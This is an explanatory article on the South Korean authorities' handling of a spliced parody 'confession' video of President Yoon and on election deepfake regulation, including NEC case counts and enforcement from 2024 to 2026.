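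Open Net says the police arrested her, but The Asia Business Daily's *Subtitle "Yoon Faces Death Penalty Demand" Added to Korea-Japan Summit Footage* reports that they booked her without detention. She was suspected of obstruction of business and copyright infringement, not defamation. The broadcaster had reported her after receiving many complaint calls. Those calls are some evidence that viewers were confused or annoyed, and the police never publicly produced such evidence for the confession video. Open Net replied that the image had not interrupted any broadcast, and that altering a copyrighted work is a crime only if it threatens the copyright holder's reputation.

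Neither of these charges requires a false statement about a person or a purpose to disparage one, so they avoid the hardest questions in the confession case. State broadcaster KTV had filed a copyright complaint against the singer Baek Ja over a satirical song about Yoon in February 2024, the same month as the PPP's complaint. KTV withdrew it after Yoon's impeachment, according to Open Net's *KTV Withdraws the Copyright Complaint Over the Satirical Video of the President* (2025).

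The Seoul cyber unit that had referred the five people over the confession video was more lenient in a case it decided after the change of government. In August 2025 it declined to refer 12 people, ten of them MBC staff, over the broadcaster's subtitle on remarks Yoon made during a 2022 visit to the United States. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Decide Not to Refer MBC Reporters Over "Biden-Nallimyeon" Subtitle Controversy* gives insufficient evidence as the reason. MBC was subtitling words that Yoon had really spoken, while the confession video put his words in a new order, so the different outcomes do not show that the police simply follow whoever is in power. The YTN case also shows that the police were still willing to pursue political jokes under Lee. The law on defamation has changed little, since the Network Act revision of December 2025 kept the criminal penalty, according to Civicus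 Monitor.

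## The video's place in the April 2024 election

The KCSC voted to block the confession video 47 days before the general election of 10 April 2024, when officials were concerned about deepfakes. On 19 February the NEC announced a task force against AI-made deception, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). Later that week the police asked the KCSC to remove the clip. On the day of the KCSC's vote, Lee Sang-in, deputy head of the Korea Communications Commission, urged platform companies to make "more active and pre-emptive self-regulatory efforts" before elections, South China Morning Post reported. DW's *South Korea battling deepfakes ahead of key election* (2024) shows that the authorities were still promising firm action on 1 April. The clip was made without AI, but it was easy to mistake for the deepfakes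 officials had been warning about.

### How each side used the episode

The president's spokesperson said removing the video was more urgent because the election was less than two months away, while critics of Yoon's office saw the approaching vote as a reason for officials to leave political speech alone. The PPP was competing for seats in that election when it filed its criminal complaint, which made it the accuser in a case about criticism of its own president.

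Critics told the South China Morning Post that officials and the PPP were exploiting the incident to silence opponents before the vote. Kim Seo-joong, a communications professor at Sungkonghoe University, said the government had low approval ratings and was "highly sensitive" to criticism. Earlier events give some support to this view. In September 2023 prosecutors raided Newstapa and the broadcaster JTBC over a report on Yoon's time as a prosecutor, and charged several journalists with defamation.

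The main English-language reports quote no politicians from the Democratic Party, the main opposition, on the clip, though its candidates may have raised it in Korean. The political criticism in those reports came from the media workers' union and civil society groups. According to Open Net, the union's chair, Yoon Chang-hyeon, told the protest of 27 February that the Seoul police chief had breached his duty of neutrality and was trying to intervene in the election. He quoted the president's remark that satire is a citizen's right and invited the police to raid his house too. Oh Byoung-il of the Progressive Network Center accepted that the country should discuss which election deepfakes to regulate, but called the removal of a simple parody a step backwards.

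The accusation of intervention is hard to prove. The police were investigating a formal complaint, which does not show that they wanted to help the PPP. There are better grounds for the accusation in their choice to request the clip's removal and their chief's choice to mention the suspect's party work two days before the vote.

### What the NEC counted

NEC staff searched social media and online community sites for posts that might break the new rules. An NEC official said staff reviewed and investigated suspected posts step by step and did not rely on one company's detection program, according to The Korea Times' *Deepfakes swirl in Korea ahead of general elections* (2024). In the same article, Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, said people could make believable fakes much faster than the NEC could verify them.

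From 29 January to 16 February, the NEC found 129 deepfakes that it considered illegal. The Nation Thailand extends this period to 20 February, but the NEC published the figure on 19 February. *Korea, Republic of*, a summary of the election by the intergovernmental body International IDEA, starts it on 19 January, but the ban began only on 29 January.

By the eve of the vote, the total number of deepfake cases had reached 387. The Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases* lists 384 deletion requests, two requests to comply with the law and one warning. The National Election Commission (NEC) reported 152 other election-law violations to the authorities during the campaign, but it filed no criminal complaint over a deepfake until May 2025. *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* (Choi,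 2025) reported in April 2025 that no one had yet been indicted under the new provision. Later official comparisons give 388 cases for 2024, and nobody has explained the extra case.

As the vote approached, the number of deepfakes the NEC found fell from about seven a day up to 16 February to about five a day afterwards. The first searches may have picked up a backlog of older posts, or the law may have deterred some people. Deepfakes were a tiny part of the NEC's online work. It sent 72,964 deletion requests under the general rules on internet campaigning, about 190 for every deepfake request.

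A "case" in these figures is a post that NEC staff found and judged to break Article 82-8. Press reports variously call the 129 cases deepfakes, pieces of media content and suspected posts, so it is unclear whether the NEC counted copies of one video separately. The total depends on how many people were searching, where they looked and how strictly they read the law. It does not measure audience size, so a post with a dozen viewers counts the same as a post with a million.

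Deletion requests did not always get posts removed. The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that 11,105 of the 251,379 illegal posts detected in four elections from 2022 to 2025 stayed online despite NEC requests. Those figures cover every kind of violation. The problem was worst on foreign platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, where the confession video also circulated.

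The confession video was almost certainly not among the 129 cases. The count ended on 16 February, before the week the clip went viral, and on 22 February the NEC said the clip did not violate the election law. Given that opinion, the NEC is also very unlikely to have added the clip to the later total, although it published no list of the posts. Newspapers encouraged the confusion by printing the figure beside the story. The Asia Business Daily's *War Against Deepfakes* went from the clip to an earlier fake of Yoon and then to the 129 cases, as if they belonged together.

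### Incident 673

*Incident 673* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, could cause the same confusion. It concerns the deepfakes found before the 2024 election and lists Yoon among those harmed, along with South Korean voters, "democratic integrity" and "journalistic integrity". A reader who knows about the confession video might assume that it is why Yoon is listed.

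The entry does not mention the video. It describes "at least 129 deepfake videos and images" and is dated 19 February 2024, the day of the NEC's announcement. Its only source is the Korea Times report of the NEC official's remarks. The article's only example involving Yoon is the AI-made video from 2022 that seemed to show him endorsing a local candidate. The 2022 video is probably why the database lists him as harmed, though the entry gives no reason.

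The entry is also weak evidence about who made the 129 deepfakes. It lists "political groups" and "information manipulation actors" as the alleged developers and deployers, but the article identifies no one behind the deepfakes. Incident 673 records the NEC's announcement and does not show that the confession video used AI or harmed Yoon.

### The result and the question of effect

The Democratic Party won 175 of the 300 seats and the PPP won 108, according to International IDEA. Turnout was 67%, the highest for a National Assembly election in 32 years. *The 2024 South Korean National Assembly Election* (Spinelli, 2024) describes the vote as an implicit referendum on Yoon, who had been in office for two years.

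No poll, audience measurement or academic study of the clip's effect on voters is known, and International IDEA attributes no seats to it. Yoon's party, the PPP, lost the election two months after the clip became news, but the defeat is not evidence that the video worked. Yoon's approval ratings were already low when the clip became news, voters had two years of his government to judge, and the clip repeated general criticisms without offering new facts. To isolate the clip's effect, researchers would have needed to ask voters whether they had seen it and compare those who had with similar voters who had not.

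Press accounts of other elections often link manipulated videos to the results. The Asia Business Daily wrote that people had cited one as a major reason for Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu's defeat in Turkey's 2023 presidential election. *AI for President* credits Yoon's own campaign deepfake with helping him into office. Neither article includes a measurement of the effect. Bae Sang-hoon, a police administration professor at Woosuk University, told Choi Jeong-yoon that sensational material can leave lasting impressions, especially on voters without strong party ties. His expectation is reasonable, but it is not a finding about this clip.

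Seungmin (Helen) Lee, however, wrote in The Diplomat's *South Korea disinformation* coverage in May 2024 that the country had managed to limit the impact of AI deepfakes on the election. The National Election Commission's totals cannot show whether she was right, because they count posts rather than measure their effect on voters. Her claim concerns AI deepfakes, so it would not cover the confession video.

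### Did the block draw attention to the clip?

The authorities' response brought the video more press coverage. It had been online for three months when the police request became public on 22 February, and within days newspapers in several countries were writing about it. The Korea Times, The Nation Thailand and South China Morning Post quoted the false confession in their reports on the government's efforts to suppress it. People who never opened TikTok could read the video's claim that Yoon's government was "incompetent and corrupt". Police briefings on 26 February, 20 March and 8 April then kept the story in the news almost until the vote.

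Whether more people watched the clip is much less certain. Yoon Min-sik dates the surge to the week of the police request. The request could have caused the surge, or the police could have been responding to it. Daily view or search figures for the clip could show which came first, but none are public.

The investigation may also have discouraged sharing. The Asia Business Daily reported that one suspect changed their social media account after questioning. Others who heard about the case may have decided not to post. But eight groups reacted by reposting the video on 1 April, which is the clearest evidence that the official response produced new copies. Nobody knows how many people saw those copies.

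### AI in Korean campaigns from 2022 to 2026

Two years before the confession video, Yoon's own campaign used an AI double of him called "AI Yoon". Every day for two months before the March 2022 presidential election, his staff chose a voter's question and wrote an answer for the avatar to deliver. According to *AI for President*, the answers began with policy and moved on to his personality type and favourite karaoke songs. The avatar also insulted his opponent, Lee Jae-myung. Lee first disparaged the idea, then introduced his own avatar two weeks before the vote. The legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported in January 2022 that the NEC allowed such videos if the campaign labelled them as deepfakes and avoided false claims and slander.

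AI Yoon was a deepfake that Yoon had approved and that viewers knew was artificial. The confession video used real footage without his consent, and only some copies were labeled. In both, Yoon seemed to say things he had never said. The use of AI therefore does not reliably indicate whether a video deceives anyone.

The avatar also helped bring about the ban. Before the local elections of June 2022, some PPP candidates used an AI avatar of Yoon to fake his endorsement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The NEC could do little because the law provided no penalty. When a parliamentary committee took up the problem in November 2023, it first leaned towards allowing labelled AI material. Jang Dong-hyeok, a PPP member who now leads the party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, and the committee moved to a complete ban for the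 last 90 days before an election.

The number of detected deepfakes rose steeply in the June 2025 presidential election. The NEC had about 500 people monitoring for them, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*, and made 10,510 deletion requests. Choi Jeong-yoon reported that one video, in which Yoon appeared to pull a wig off the PPP politician Han Dong-hoon, had nearly 1.4 million views.

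| Election | Deepfake deletion requests | NEC criminal complaints over deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| National Assembly, April 2024 | 384 by 9 April | None |
| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | At least one, against three people |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | Two by 20 May |

The count rose about 27-fold from 2024 to 2025, even though the 2025 campaign lasted only two months. AI tools had become easier to use, but a presidential race also attracts more attention than an Assembly election. The count depends on the size of the monitoring effort too, so the rise does not show that voters saw 27 times as many deepfakes.

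The NEC filed its first complaint over deepfake electioneering on 29 May 2025, five days before the vote. The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* describes the accused as three YouTube channel operators. The NEC accused them of posting images of candidates in prison uniforms 35 times and of making ten videos in which AI-generated announcers promoted or attacked candidates. Unlike the confession video, these posts targeted people on the ballot.

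In December 2025 a local branch of the NEC fined two people 5 million won (about $3,400) each, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The fines were probably for missing labels, since they came outside the 90-day period and were below the minimum for breaking the ban. In February 2026 the NEC reported Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to head a district in Ulsan, over a fake news video claiming that *TIME* magazine had endorsed him. Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first complaint under the deepfake provisions, but the three YouTubers had already faced one. Park was more likely the first candidate to face one, which fits the account in the OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026).

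By 20 May 2026, ahead of the June local elections, the NEC had made 8,832 deletion requests, filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings. A week later the deletion requests had reached 10,319, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, and officials expected them to pass the 2025 total. As in 2024, the NEC dealt with deepfakes almost entirely by asking platforms to delete posts.

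The authorities now also rely on detection software. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the interior ministry says its model is about 92% accurate. The model examines the overall flow of a video and looks for traces of manipulation in areas such as the face. A video like the Yoon confession would be hard for it to detect, because the face and voice are genuine and only the order of the words is false.
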